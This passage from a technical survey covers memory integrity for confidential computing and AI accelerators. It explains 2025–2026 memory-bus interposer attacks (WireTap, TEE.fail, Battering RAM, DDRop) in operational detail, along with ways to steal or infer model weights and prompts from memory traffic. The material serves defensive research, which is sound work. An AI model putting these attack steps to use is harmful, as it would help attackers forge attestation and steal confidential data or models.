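*InvisiMem* (Aga and Narayanasamy, 2017) applies the idea to stacked memory with a logic die at the bottom. The logic die checks every write and stores the data with a new tag. On a read, it verifies the stored tag and computes another for the trip back. The design also hides addresses and timing from anyone watching the bus. Its overheads in performance, space, energy and bandwidth are one to two orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier solutions. But hiding addresses used to add extremely high overhead, so the comparison is probably a poor guide to the overhead of freshness alone.

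InvisiMem requires the user to trust the logic die and the vertical connections inside the stack. *SecDDR* considers this reasonable for a stack, where tapping the connections means taking apart the silicon, but not for a memory module, where the wires between chips are exposed on the board. The paper also notes that the Hybrid Memory Cube, which InvisiMem was designed for, has failed commercially. HBM stacks also have a base die, so a similar scheme might work there if the manufacturer added the cryptography.

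*SecDDR* is designed for ordinary memory modules and trusts only the processor and the chips on the module that store error-correction bits. On a write, the processor computes a normal tag from the data and address, then encrypts it with a pad made from the transfer counter. The error-correction chip removes the pad and stores the plain tag without checking it. On a read, the chip encrypts the tag with a new pad, and the processor decrypts and verifies it. If an attacker on the bus replays an old block with its old encrypted tag, the processor decrypts the tag with a pad that doesn't match, and the check fails.

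The design needs extra measures for writes that never reach their destination, since the old block and tag would otherwise still be valid:

- If the attacker drops a write, the memory's counter falls behind the processor's and all later reads fail.
- If the attacker redirects a write to another address, an encrypted 16-bit checksum over the data and address no longer matches, and the chip refuses the write.
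- If the attacker turns a write into a read, the counters disagree, because reads use even values and writes use odd ones.

A module that the attacker removes and puts back later also has the wrong counter. At startup, the processor has to check each module's certificate and agree on a key with the module, so the memory manufacturer becomes part of the trust boundary.

In simulation, *SecDDR* with AES-XTS ran within 1% of a system that only encrypts its memory, and 18.8% faster than the 64-way tree. About half of that gain comes from avoiding counter-mode encryption, since *SecDDR* in counter mode was 9.6% faster than the tree. A version of InvisiMem adapted to modules ran 7.2% slower than *SecDDR*, mainly because it needs a central buffer chip that slows the memory. The added logic should take less than 1.5 square millimetres on each error-correction chip. These figures are estimates, and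 the scheme requires memory manufacturers to change their chips.

Recent work also tries to reduce the overhead of checking freshness without trusting the memory. *SecScale* replaces the tree of counters with a "forest" of MACs and lets the processor use data before checking finishes. This hides the delay, but the processor must then keep the effects of unverified data from leaving the chip. An inference server could do this by holding each token until all the checks for that step are complete. Such designs can reduce the overhead only so far, because Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa proved that checking an untrusted memory from a small trusted store has an overhead that grows roughly with the logarithm of the memory's size. Channel authentication avoids this overhead only because it trusts part of the memory.

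### What the proof assumes and how to respond to a failure

Gueron proves that an attacker who has seen up to about $2^{56}$ tagged blocks can forge one with probability at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{AES}} + 2^{-56}\left(1 + 2^{-16}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{AES}}$ is the chance of telling AES apart from a random permutation, which cryptographers believe is tiny. Watching the bus hardly improves on a blind guess. Every wrong guess forces a restart with new keys, and even if a restart took only a millisecond, the attacker would need about two million years on average.

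The proof assumes that the chip generates its keys at random when it starts, uses separate keys for encryption and tags, and never lets them leave the die. It also assumes that the engine never uses the same version number twice for the same address. A 56-bit counter would take at least eight years of continuous writing to run out, and the engine must stop and change keys before it does. The processor must also work correctly, so the proof does not cover bugs that expose a key or skip a check. It does not cover traffic analysis either, because the engine leaves addresses visible.

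The attacker must also get only one guess per set of keys, and whether that holds depends on what the processor does when a check fails. Gueron's engine discards the data before they reach the processor's cache and locks the memory controller, so the machine hangs until someone restarts it. Intel's newer integrity mode returns a fixed pattern marked as poisoned, and what happens next depends partly on the software. The response matters more when tags are short, because at one guess per millisecond an attacker would get past a 28-bit tag in about three days on average. A processor with tags that short should shut down or change keys after very few failures.

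A failed check may also come from an accidental bit flip, and *SecDDR* acknowledges that the processor can't tell this from a replay. SGX's alias check has a similar problem, so Johnson and colleagues run error correction first to keep a correctable fault from disabling SGX. It makes sense to correct errors before checking tags, too. If a check still fails after correction, an inference server should stop sending output, record the address and time, and restart with new keys before it recovers its data.

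The operator should keep a count of these failures across restarts. *SecDDR*'s checksum is only 16 bits, so an attacker could eventually guess it unless someone notices the wrong guesses. At the highest error rate the DDR standard allows, accidental command and address errors occur about once every 11 days on each memory channel. An attacker who guessed no more often than that would need nearly 1,400 years for an even chance of success. But if the operator cleared each alarm and restarted the machine, an attacker who guessed a thousand times a day would need less than two months.

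## Memory interposers against encrypted servers, 2025 and 2026

Current server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory without an integrity tree. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers tested that design with four memory interposers. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and TEE.fail, which only read signals on the memory bus. Groups around KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM and DDRop, which interfere with those signals. All four attacks assume that the attacker also controls the server's system software, which is the usual assumption in confidential computing.

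The experiments all targeted the DDR modules of a server's main processor. None tested accelerator memory, although TEE.fail undermined the evidence that customers receive about their GPUs.

### Reading keys from repeated ciphertext

The WireTap researchers extracted a key that signs attestation reports on third-generation Intel Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. The key belongs to Intel's quoting enclave, a program that SGX isolates from the rest of the machine. The researchers exploited the codebook weakness of AES-XTS. They recorded the ciphertexts of values they knew, recognised them in the enclave's traffic and worked out the key. They could then sign attestation reports indistinguishable from genuine ones. Keysight's *Security Highlight* puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000.

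Repeated ciphertexts can expose a private key during signing, even though the key looks like random data and the attacker has no dictionary entry for it. Each signature uses a new secret number, and the signing program uses that number's digits to look up precomputed values in a table. The values are public, and an attacker who can recognise them in encrypted form learns which ones the program looked up, which reveals the secret number. The attacker can then calculate the private key from that number and the finished signature.

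TEE.fail, named after trusted execution environments (a general term for this kind of hardware isolation), extended the method to DDR5. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a setup that costs under $1,000 and uses second-hand equipment within reach of hobbyists. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Their device could observe only one of the server's memory channels, so they also needed control of the operating system to move the data they wanted onto that channel. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

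From a single signing operation on a fifth-generation Xeon, the researchers recovered a more valuable key than the one stolen in the WireTap attack. Intel certifies this key for each platform, and the platform uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Both SGX and TDX, Intel's technology for isolating whole virtual machines, depend on it. With the stolen key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and forge any SGX or TDX report on any processor. The machine they took it from had a fully trusted, up-to-date status.

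Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes share a master key inside SGX enclaves. They read one node's private key directly from its memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key. The attack did not require any of Intel's keys, so better protection of the attestation keys would not have prevented it.

AMD's newest server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It restricts only software, so it has no effect on a device attached to the bus. On a Zen 5 processor with this feature, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The code they attacked takes the same time whatever the key is, which is a standard precaution against timing attacks, but the keys leaked through the contents of memory.

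### Borrowed evidence about a GPU

A customer who rents a GPU for confidential computing relies on two attestation reports. The GPU signs one about itself, and the server's processor signs one about the virtual machine that controls the GPU. The TEE.fail researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, call this virtual machine the trust anchor for Nvidia's scheme. The customer can't inspect the server, so only trusted software in the virtual machine can confirm that the GPU report came from the GPU in use.

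Once the attacker can forge the processor's report, that confirmation is worthless. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

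An owner of a secret model who accepts the two reports would send the key for decrypting the weights to a machine whose operator can read everything on it. This could be as bad for the owner as an attack that breaks a GPU's own key or reads its memory, though the researchers did not need to do either. Stronger checks on the GPU's memory would not prevent this, because the model might never run on a GPU that has them switched on.

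### Redirecting addresses after startup

Battering RAM used a device costing under $50 to change addresses on their way to DDR4 memory, creating aliases. The servers' memory encryption did not guarantee that a block was in the right place or that it was current.

Server versions of Intel's SGX encrypt all enclaves' memory with one key, so the researchers could move ciphertext from a victim's enclave into their own, where the processor decrypted it for them. They could also write to the victim's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine a separate key, which blocks this method. According to Keysight, the researchers instead recorded a legitimate virtual machine's encrypted launch measurement, a hash that identifies the software the machine started with. They replayed it while starting a virtual machine with a backdoor, and AMD's security processor then attested that the backdoored machine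 was genuine.

Battering RAM passed the alias checks in both makers' processors because it leaves addresses unchanged during startup and creates the alias only later. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on a software attack against AMD's security processor, describes this as evading a static check. AMD had added protection in firmware after BadRAM, an aliasing attack from December 2024, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM bypassed it. KU Leuven said in its announcement that the attack leaves no trace.

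### A write that never arrives

DDR5 uses a redesigned command format that makes this kind of aliasing impractical. DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, drops writes instead. The parts for one device cost $159, excluding labour and development. An attacker can install the device in minutes and do everything else in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

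The encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest data written. If an attacker drops a write, the old ciphertext and any tag stored with it remain in memory and still match, so the processor accepts them. A version number stored in the same memory would not help, because the attacker could drop its update too. The processor needs a record of the write that the attacker can't reach, such as the root of an integrity tree.

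On TDX, the researchers dropped writes to page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. TDX keeps these tables in encrypted memory, and only trusted firmware may change them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first writes empty entries. If the attacker drops those writes, the table keeps its old contents, which the attacker has arranged to decrypt into useful entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step succeeds every time.

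The attacker's next options depend on which of two integrity modes the server uses. Logical integrity, the default, stores a mark with each block to show whether a TDX virtual machine or ordinary software wrote it. Cryptographic integrity adds Intel's optional tag.

| Change to a TDX virtual machine's memory | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor overwrites a block through ordinary software | Detected | Detected |
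| Another TDX virtual machine overwrites a block, using its own key | Missed | Detected |
| An old block from the same virtual machine stays at its old address | Missed | Missed |

In the default mode, the researchers attacked a victim's virtual machine through the second gap. Each virtual machine has a TDX setting that determines whether the hypervisor may debug it, which includes reading its memory. Without the victim's key, the attacker can't choose the setting's value but can overwrite it with ciphertext that decrypts to a random one. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on, so the attack takes two attempts on average. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory as plaintext, and the attacker restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running and its attestation status doesn't change.

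Cryptographic integrity would stop this, because a block written under another key has the wrong tag. It doesn't stop attackers from tampering with their own virtual machine, where blocks are already written under the right key. The researchers started a virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. TDX then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. For someone sending a secret model to a rented server, this may be more worrying than the theft of a running model, which requires the default mode and a victim on the same machine. An attacker with a forged report can persuade the owner to hand over the model in either mode.

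DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD than on Intel, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. AMD's SEV-SNP also lacks a freshness check, so a virtual machine can keep using outdated data, but the demonstrations of full control and forged attestation were on Intel's TDX.

### Which checks could have caught them

The table compares the checks that might have detected each attack. Some failed, and others were missing from the machines the researchers tested.

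| Check | WireTap and TEE.fail | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias check at startup | No alias to find | Present, but the alias appeared later | No alias to find |
| Alert for a faulty memory command | No faulty command | Did not stop the attack | Present, but the device suppressed the alert |
| Bus speed | Slowed, but nothing acted on it | No slowdown reported | Full speed |
| Tag over data and address | No altered data to detect | Would detect moved blocks; not available on the Xeons attacked | Optional on recent Xeons; misses old blocks |
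| Integrity tree with version numbers | Nothing to detect, but the ciphertext would stop repeating | Would detect moved and old blocks | Would detect the old block |

The slowed memory bus was a missed opportunity to detect these attacks. WireTap ran the memory at 1,333 million transfers per second, less than half the top speed of DDR4 on that generation of Xeon. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the TEE.fail researchers also lowered the memory clock, yet their machine still counted as fully trusted. A customer could try to measure memory speed from inside the virtual machine, but a cheap module or a crowded server can also slow memory, and DDRop has since removed the need to slow the bus.

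In DDRop, the memory module detected the faulty command, but the attacker's device sat on the path of the error report and blocked it. The absence of a signal on that path normally means there is no error, so a blocked report looks the same as normal operation. A more robust design would require proof that each write arrived, as *SecDDR* does with its transfer counters.

Tags would have helped against Battering RAM, and Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as additional protection against attacks that use aliases. But tags would not catch every use of an alias. If the device diverts a write to another address, the old block and its old tag stay in place, as in DDRop.

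The version number is the part of a tree that helps against the passive attacks. *TEE Anchor* notes that the original SGX on personal computers resisted them because its encryption changed with every write. Intel has discontinued that version, partly for performance reasons. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that updating a processor's microcode (its low-level internal instructions) can't change the memory encryption on existing processors, so servers already in use will keep the weakness until their owners replace them.

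### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD have responded to these results that attacks requiring physical access are outside the scope of their products' protections. That response depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

The vendors say, correctly, that they never promised this protection. AMD's published threat model for SEV-SNP excludes such attacks, and Intel points to a 2021 paper that says its server memory encryption has no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access. Intel therefore doesn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Chuang and colleagues don't dispute the documents, but they object that many applications use these processors precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. The person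 with physical access may then be the attacker, working at home with no time limit.

The four experiments contradict the claim, made by some companies that build on these processors, that physical attacks require a laboratory and expensive equipment. The devices cost between $50 and $1,000, and De Meulemeester and colleagues have released DDRop's designs and software to the public. The skill needed to use them is harder to measure, but it will fall as others improve on the published work.

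De Meulemeester and colleagues dispute the premise that a data centre's physical security keeps attackers away from the machines, because technicians, administrators and contractors have access as part of their work. Someone could also plant a device or swap a memory module while a server is being shipped or set up. A government could compel an operator to give it access, and KU Leuven's statement on Battering RAM mentions the state surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. Locks and cameras help against a dishonest technician, but not against a device that was already inside the server when it arrived or an operator who has to obey a court order.

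The main disagreement is over whether a customer can sensibly trust the operator's physical security while distrusting its software. The researchers think this defeats the purpose of confidential computing, which is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, who controls both. The vendors' position has some merit, because far more people can usually reach a cloud company's management software than its racks, and an intruder who breaks in over the internet can't attach anything to a memory bus. Memory encryption and access controls still protect customers from people with only software access and from remote intruders. But DDRop needs only one short visit to install a device, after which the attack runs entirely in software, so a different person can steal the data months later.

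Attestation lets a physical attack on one machine have effects beyond that machine, which also makes it harder to defend excluding physical attacks. Every SGX platform has its own signing key, so one theft exposes only one platform's identity, but Keysight points out that a customer checking a report can't know whether its key has been stolen. An attacker with one compromised server can therefore impersonate a protected server to customers who have never used the compromised one. An honest cloud provider's good physical security does little for these customers unless they can also verify that the report came from that provider.

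The vendors have kept to their position with each new attack. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to its list of affected platforms and said the new research didn't change its earlier statement. AMD announced no mitigations for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* or for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The Hacker News reported that Arm also called physical attacks out of scope after Battering RAM. According to Cybersecurity Help, Nvidia learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and acknowledged the issue. SC Media reports that Intel and AMD both acknowledge the DDRop findings and again place the attack outside their threat models.

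A vendor may still respond to an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, yet AMD released firmware fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. It probably did so because firmware could fix that problem, whereas adding freshness requires new hardware. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes physical protection for a family of adaptive chips, due as samples in the second half of 2027, which have a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the die. These chips are not server processors, and the sensors protect the silicon itself, not the wires to external memory.

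For existing servers, the practical advice is to find out who has the machine. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control, so that customers know whose physical security they are relying on. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding checks that a server is in a known cloud, or accepting only listed processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. These measures would stop someone from passing off a server at home as one in a secure data centre. A list of accepted processors would also reject a report signed with a key stolen from an unlisted processor. None of these measures detects an interposer in a listed server, so the customer still has to trust the operator's staff and suppliers, and the government with authority over them.

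## What an attacker gains from a model's memory traffic

The interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted keys and attestation reports, which are tiny compared with a model. A thief who wants the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example has to collect 70 GB and work out how the data fits together. Someone who wants to corrupt the model has to choose which of those bytes to change. How hard either job is depends largely on whether the traffic is encrypted.

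### Copying weights in plaintext

The best-known theft of a whole network from bus traffic tapped PCIe, the link between a GPU and the server's main processor. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) connected a commercial protocol analyser to that link and recorded the traffic while a model classified a single image. They tested the attack on three consumer NVIDIA GPUs and three small image classifiers, the largest with 15 million weights. Rebuilding a model took 5 to 17 minutes, and each copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images.

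Interpreting the recording took most of the effort. A single image produced millions of packets, many of them out of order, and only 1% to 2% were useful. NVIDIA doesn't document the formats, so the researchers first ran models they knew and built a database linking GPU programs to types of layer. Their analyser could store 4 GB in each direction, and the traffic for a 500 MB classifier slightly exceeded that because it included so much control data.

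NVIDIA's confidential computing now encrypts the PCIe link, which makes analyzing PCIe traffic harder, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). The weights are still plaintext in the GPU's memory. They normally cross PCIe only once, when the server loads the model, but they cross the memory bus again for every token, so a probe there that missed some of them could pick them up on a later pass.

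The architecture of a language model is often public, while its weights are secret. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) therefore gave the attacker the architecture and one correct input-output pair, and tested whether a raw copy of GPU memory would be enough to recover the model. The researchers made the copy in software, over PCIe with a modified driver. A raw copy doesn't record which bytes belong to which layer, but serving software places weights in long contiguous runs, so they only had to try reordering a few large pieces until the model gave the right output. In about eight hours they could rebuild up to 11 GB, or 16 layers of a Llama model.

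An attacker may not need a perfect copy of the memory. Lee and colleagues describe a cold-boot attack on a commercial accelerator for small devices. The attacker used the publicly documented storage format to find the weights and correct bit errors, and recovered a working network.

### Working out a network from addresses and sizes

Even if the data are encrypted, someone watching the bus can see the address and time of each request and whether it is a read or a write. For a simple network, that is enough to work out most of the design.

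Consider an accelerator that runs a small image classifier, stores each number in one byte and moves each number over the bus once per layer. The input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which takes up 3,072 bytes. The traffic comes in three bursts:

| Burst | Read from addresses that the accelerator never writes | Read from addresses written earlier | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 bytes | 3,072 bytes (the image) | 16,384 bytes |
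| 2 | 4,608 bytes | 16,384 bytes | 8,192 bytes |
| 3 | 81,920 bytes | 8,192 bytes | 10 bytes |

Activations are the only data this accelerator writes and then reads back, so the second column must be weights. A new layer begins when the accelerator starts reading the region it has just finished writing, so the three bursts correspond to three layers.

The sizes give the dimensions. A convolutional layer slides small square filters over its input, and each filter produces one output channel. For filters $K$ numbers wide, an input $W$ wide with $C$ channels, and an output $W'$ wide with $C'$ channels,

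$$\text{weights} = K^2 C\,C', \qquad \text{output} = W'^2 C', \qquad W' = \left\lfloor \frac{W + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where $S$ is the step between filter positions and $P$ is the width of a border of zeros added to the input. In the first layer $C = 3$, so $K^2C' = 144$ and $W'^2C' = 16{,}384$. Dividing one by the other gives $W'/K = 32/3$. Filters 3 wide fit, with 16 output channels and an output 32 wide. Filters 6 or 12 wide would also give whole numbers, but the output would be much wider than the image, and no sensible border produces that. So $K = 3$, and it follows that $S = 1$ and $P = 1$.

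The same calculation for the second layer gives 32 filters, again 3 wide, with a step of 2. But the traffic would be identical if the accelerator applied the filters at every position and then kept only the largest value in each two-by-two square before writing the result. That takes four times as much arithmetic, so the attacker may be able to tell the two apart by the time between reading and writing. The third layer has ten times as many weights as inputs, which suggests a fully connected layer with ten outputs, one for each class.

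A real memory bus moves whole blocks, so the attacker knows these sizes only approximately and has to consider more candidates.

### From simple accelerators to GPUs

*Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks through Side-Channel Information Leakage* (Hua et al., 2018) applied this kind of analysis to a custom accelerator with encrypted memory. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the traffic was consistent with 24 possible structures. Once trained, these had accuracies from 46.5% to 58.8%, with the original at 57.3%, so an attacker who kept the best candidate would have had a slightly more accurate network than the original. For the more complicated SqueezeNet, 329 combinations remained, or nine if its repeated modules were all alike. Three passes over the training data were enough to rule out the unpromising candidates, compared with about 70 for full training.

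An attacker can sometimes also learn about the weights themselves. Some accelerators save bandwidth by leaving out zeros when they write activations to memory. The number of values they write then depends on the weights as well as the input, so an attacker who can choose the inputs can learn something about the weights by counting writes. Encryption doesn't prevent this because it doesn't hide how much data is written.

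A model's structure is harder to infer from a GPU's memory traffic, because caches absorb part of the traffic and one layer may run as several kernels that vary from run to run. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) treated the problem like speech recognition, where a recogniser can work out an unclear word from the words around it. Context also helps identify layers, because some types commonly follow others. *DeepSniffer* trained a recogniser on most of a set of 8,500 randomly generated networks, using each kernel's running time, the amounts of data it read and wrote, and how far back in the sequence its inputs came from.

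The recovered layer sequence was wrong for 4% to 7% of layers on three well-known networks from the ResNet family, and for 14% on the more complicated NASNet. The estimates of layer dimensions were less exact. Still, the recovered designs were good enough to help with a further attack, in which small changes to an image cause a classifier to mislabel it. Changes prepared on models built from the recovered design succeeded against the victim model 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% for those prepared on models built from unrelated designs.

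Hu and colleagues emulated a memory bus probe using the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40, a GPU with GDDR5 memory, and did not attach a physical probe. They argue that addresses are easier to capture than data on such a bus because they travel at a lower frequency. This is plausible, but it may not apply to HBM inside a package.

Later work mostly extends these results to other hardware. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports full recovery of well-known convolutional networks from accelerators that reuse data on the chip in two different ways. An attacker may not need access to the bus, since *Peering Inside the Black Box* describes recovering a network's architecture from a GPU's radio emissions several metres away, even through walls. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, uses the 2018 attack as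 its representative example of an attack on memory access patterns.

### What addresses reveal about a language model

If a language model's architecture is published, an attacker learns little from most of its memory traffic. A dense model reads the same weights in the same order for every token, so the addresses only confirm what the attacker already knows. Traffic that depends on the text is more worrying.

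An attacker can tell how long the text is from the amount of KV cache data read at each step. In the earlier example, 1.3 GB per step means about 8,000 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, the memory addresses also show which experts processed each token. The choice of experts depends on the text, but it isn't obvious how much of the text an attacker could reconstruct from it.

The embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, could be the worst leak. Each step reads one row, and the row's position is the token's number in the vocabulary. A row of 8,192 one-byte numbers covers 128 blocks of 64 bytes, so its address identifies the token exactly. An attacker who knew where the table was and had the model's vocabulary, which is often public, could in principle read the conversation without decrypting anything. This could be harder in practice, because the chip may cache common rows and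 a large batch mixes many users' tokens. None of the experiments above tested this on a language model, but the risk follows from how the model uses memory. It matters to operators who rely on encryption to keep prompts secret.

### Hiding the addresses

The processor can encrypt addresses on the wires only if the memory can decrypt them, as in the InvisiMem design for stacked memory. Ordinary DRAM can't, so the processor has to make its requests look random. Storing each block at a secret but fixed position isn't enough, because an observer would still notice repeated accesses to the same position.

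Oblivious RAM solves this by moving a block every time the processor uses it. One common design arranges the memory as a binary tree and assigns each block to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a block, the controller reads everything on its path, assigns the block to a new random path, then re-encrypts the old path and writes it back. The observer sees only a random path each time. For the 1.25 billion blocks in 80 GB, the tree has about 30 levels, so with four blocks at each node, the controller moves about 240 blocks to deliver one.

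Better designs reduce this considerably. Hu and colleagues put the overhead at up to ten times the bandwidth, which they consider impractical for GPUs. At ten times the traffic, the example model would slow from about 270 tokens per second to 27.

A dense language model shouldn't need oblivious RAM for most of its data, since its weight reads don't depend on the text. The operator could hide only the reads that do. Reading the entire token table at every step would hide which row the model needed. For a table of 128,000 rows, or about 1 GB, this adds 1.5% to the traffic. Padding the KV cache reads from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 would add another 1.3 GB, or just under 2%, and the observer would learn only that the text was no longer than 16,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to protect, because reading every expert for every token would lose the benefit of reading only a few.

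Defences with lower overhead obscure the access pattern without hiding it completely. Dummy reads and writes do little against a trained recogniser. When Hu and colleagues added up to 30% random noise to their measurements, the error rate rose only from 8% to 16%. They think fake dependencies would work better, with the processor reading back data it doesn't need so that unconnected layers appear connected.

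Jain and colleagues use software that rearranges the weights by scattering a model's 2 MB memory pages and updating the GPU's address tables so that programs can still find the data. Shuffling reduced the share of measured address ranges that occupied contiguous memory from over 90% to less than 3%. Their attack could then no longer rebuild even a 64 MB model from a raw copy of memory in eight hours. A shuffle takes between 1.5 and 3 seconds and does not slow inference between shuffles. They also fill the PCIe link with dummy transfers, which increases the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes but also slows model loading.

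Shuffling the pages protects against a raw copy because the copy doesn't record the order in which the model uses them. A probe that sees addresses on the memory bus can record that order. The accelerator reads the first layer's pages first, wherever they are, so one decode step should be enough to undo most of the shuffle. The suggested interval of about a thousand steps between shuffles would give such a probe plenty of time. The stated aim is to make theft more expensive, not to guarantee secrecy.

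### Altering weights on the way to the chip

An attacker can also change what the accelerator receives. *Deep-Dup* (Rakin and Luo, 2020) did this on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture and which several cloud customers may share. One customer's circuits drew so much power that they disturbed the supply to the whole chip. While the victim's weights were moving from external memory to the on-chip buffer, the disturbance caused some packets of weights to arrive twice, with the duplicate replacing the data that should have come next. The paper applies this attack to image classification and object detection.

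The victim received genuine weights in the wrong place, which is a form of splicing, although the attacker never touched the memory or its wires. A tag that covers the address would reveal the duplicate if the chip checked it after the point where the fault occurs. A check in the memory controller would miss a fault between the controller and the buffer. The DRAM still holds the right weights afterwards, as it does after injection on the bus.

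Choosing what to change matters as well. Lee and colleagues note that networks usually tolerate small random errors, which is why bit-flip attacks search for the few most harmful bits. Someone tampering with encrypted memory can't choose the result, since changing any part of a 16-byte piece under AES-XTS turns the whole piece into noise. How bad this is depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the 16 bytes hold eight weights, and a random value has a one in four chance of being $2^{65}$ or larger in size. The chance that at least one of the eight is that large is

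$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 90\%$$

and a single weight of that size would probably reduce the output to nonsense. If the weights are one-byte integers, none can go beyond the format's normal range, and the model may well absorb the damage. Blind tampering with encrypted weights is therefore likely to be either obvious or useless, which makes it better suited to sabotage than to anything subtle.

### A changed weight or a changed activation

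A weight changed in the memory cells affects every user until someone reloads the model. A change made only in transit to the accelerator, as in *Deep-Dup*, lasts until the accelerator next fetches a clean copy.

A changed activation can have lasting effects in a language model, even though the accelerator soon replaces it. Later layers compute the token's keys and values from the wrong activation and store them in the KV cache, where every later step reads them. If the error also changes the chosen token, the wrong token becomes part of the text. One altered activation can therefore spoil the rest of an answer, but the damage normally stays within one user's conversation.

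Lee and colleagues mention that an attacker could alter activations without a probe by hiding a malicious circuit in the memory controller during design or manufacture. The circuit would change the activations as the accelerator writes them to DRAM. If it acts before the controller computes the tag, the tag matches the altered data.

From the outputs alone, the altered activation is usually harder to notice. An operator can look for a changed weight by running test prompts with known answers. If a prompt has a probability $p$ of exposing the change, then $N$ independent prompts find it with probability

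$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

so even at $p = 1\%$, 300 prompts give a 95% chance. An attacker can make $p$ very small by choosing weights that matter only for particular inputs, but a comparison with the original weights would still show the change.

Running more test prompts won't detect an activation that was corrupted only once. By the time anyone runs them, the accelerator has overwritten the corrupted value, and the only trace is an odd answer in one conversation. Language models sometimes give odd answers anyway, and many services choose tokens partly at random, so getting a different answer on a second try is weak evidence of tampering. If the software gives repeatable results, the operator could record the random choices and recompute the whole conversation, but doing that for every request would double the computing bill.

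## Cheaper checks that use the regularity of neural networks

An integrity tree catches replayed activations, but it uses bandwidth to track each block's version number, a count of how many times the processor has written the block. A server's main processor can't avoid this because its programs may write to memory in any order. An accelerator running a neural network mostly follows a schedule fixed in advance, so it can calculate a block's version number from its current position in the schedule. Because the version number never leaves the chip, an attacker can't tamper with it, and the chip doesn't need a tree to protect it.

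### Version numbers from the schedule

*MGX* requires each write to an address to use a new version number, and each read to use the number from the latest write to that address. Blocks at different addresses can share a number because the tag also covers the address, so one number is enough for a layer's entire output.

The chip needs two counters. The model counter goes up when the server loads new weights, and the input counter goes up with each new input. Take a network with three layers that keeps its activations in two blocks of external memory, A and B, and overwrites them in turn. Suppose the model counter is at 5 and the input counter at 41. The version number of an activation combines the input counter with its place in the network:

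| Step | Version of the weights | Activations read | Activations written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the input | | | A, version (41, 1) |
| Layer 1 | 5 | A, version (41, 1) | B, version (41, 2) |
| Layer 2 | 5 | B, version (41, 2) | A, version (41, 3) |
| Layer 3 | 5 | A, version (41, 3) | B, version (41, 4) |

Now suppose an attacker copies the ciphertext $c_{\text{old}}$ and the tag in block A right after the chip loads the input, and restores both just before layer 3 reads the block. The chip has reached layer 3, so it computes a tag with version (41, 3), and the comparison fails:

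$$\mathrm{MAC}_k\big(A, (41,3), c_{\text{old}}\big) \neq \mathrm{MAC}_k\big(A, (41,1), c_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Data from the same point in the previous input would fail too, because their version is (40, 3). The check would also catch a dropped write, as in the DDRop attack, since block A would still hold data with version (41, 1).

If the version number has 64 bits and the layer number uses eight of them, the chip can process $2^{56}$ inputs before it has to change keys. At a million inputs per second, that takes about 2,300 years. A layer that writes partial results to memory several times needs a separate version number for each write. *MGX* handles recurrent networks, which feed their output back in, by treating the repeated passes as one long network. For a language model, advancing the input counter at every decode step would probably be simplest.

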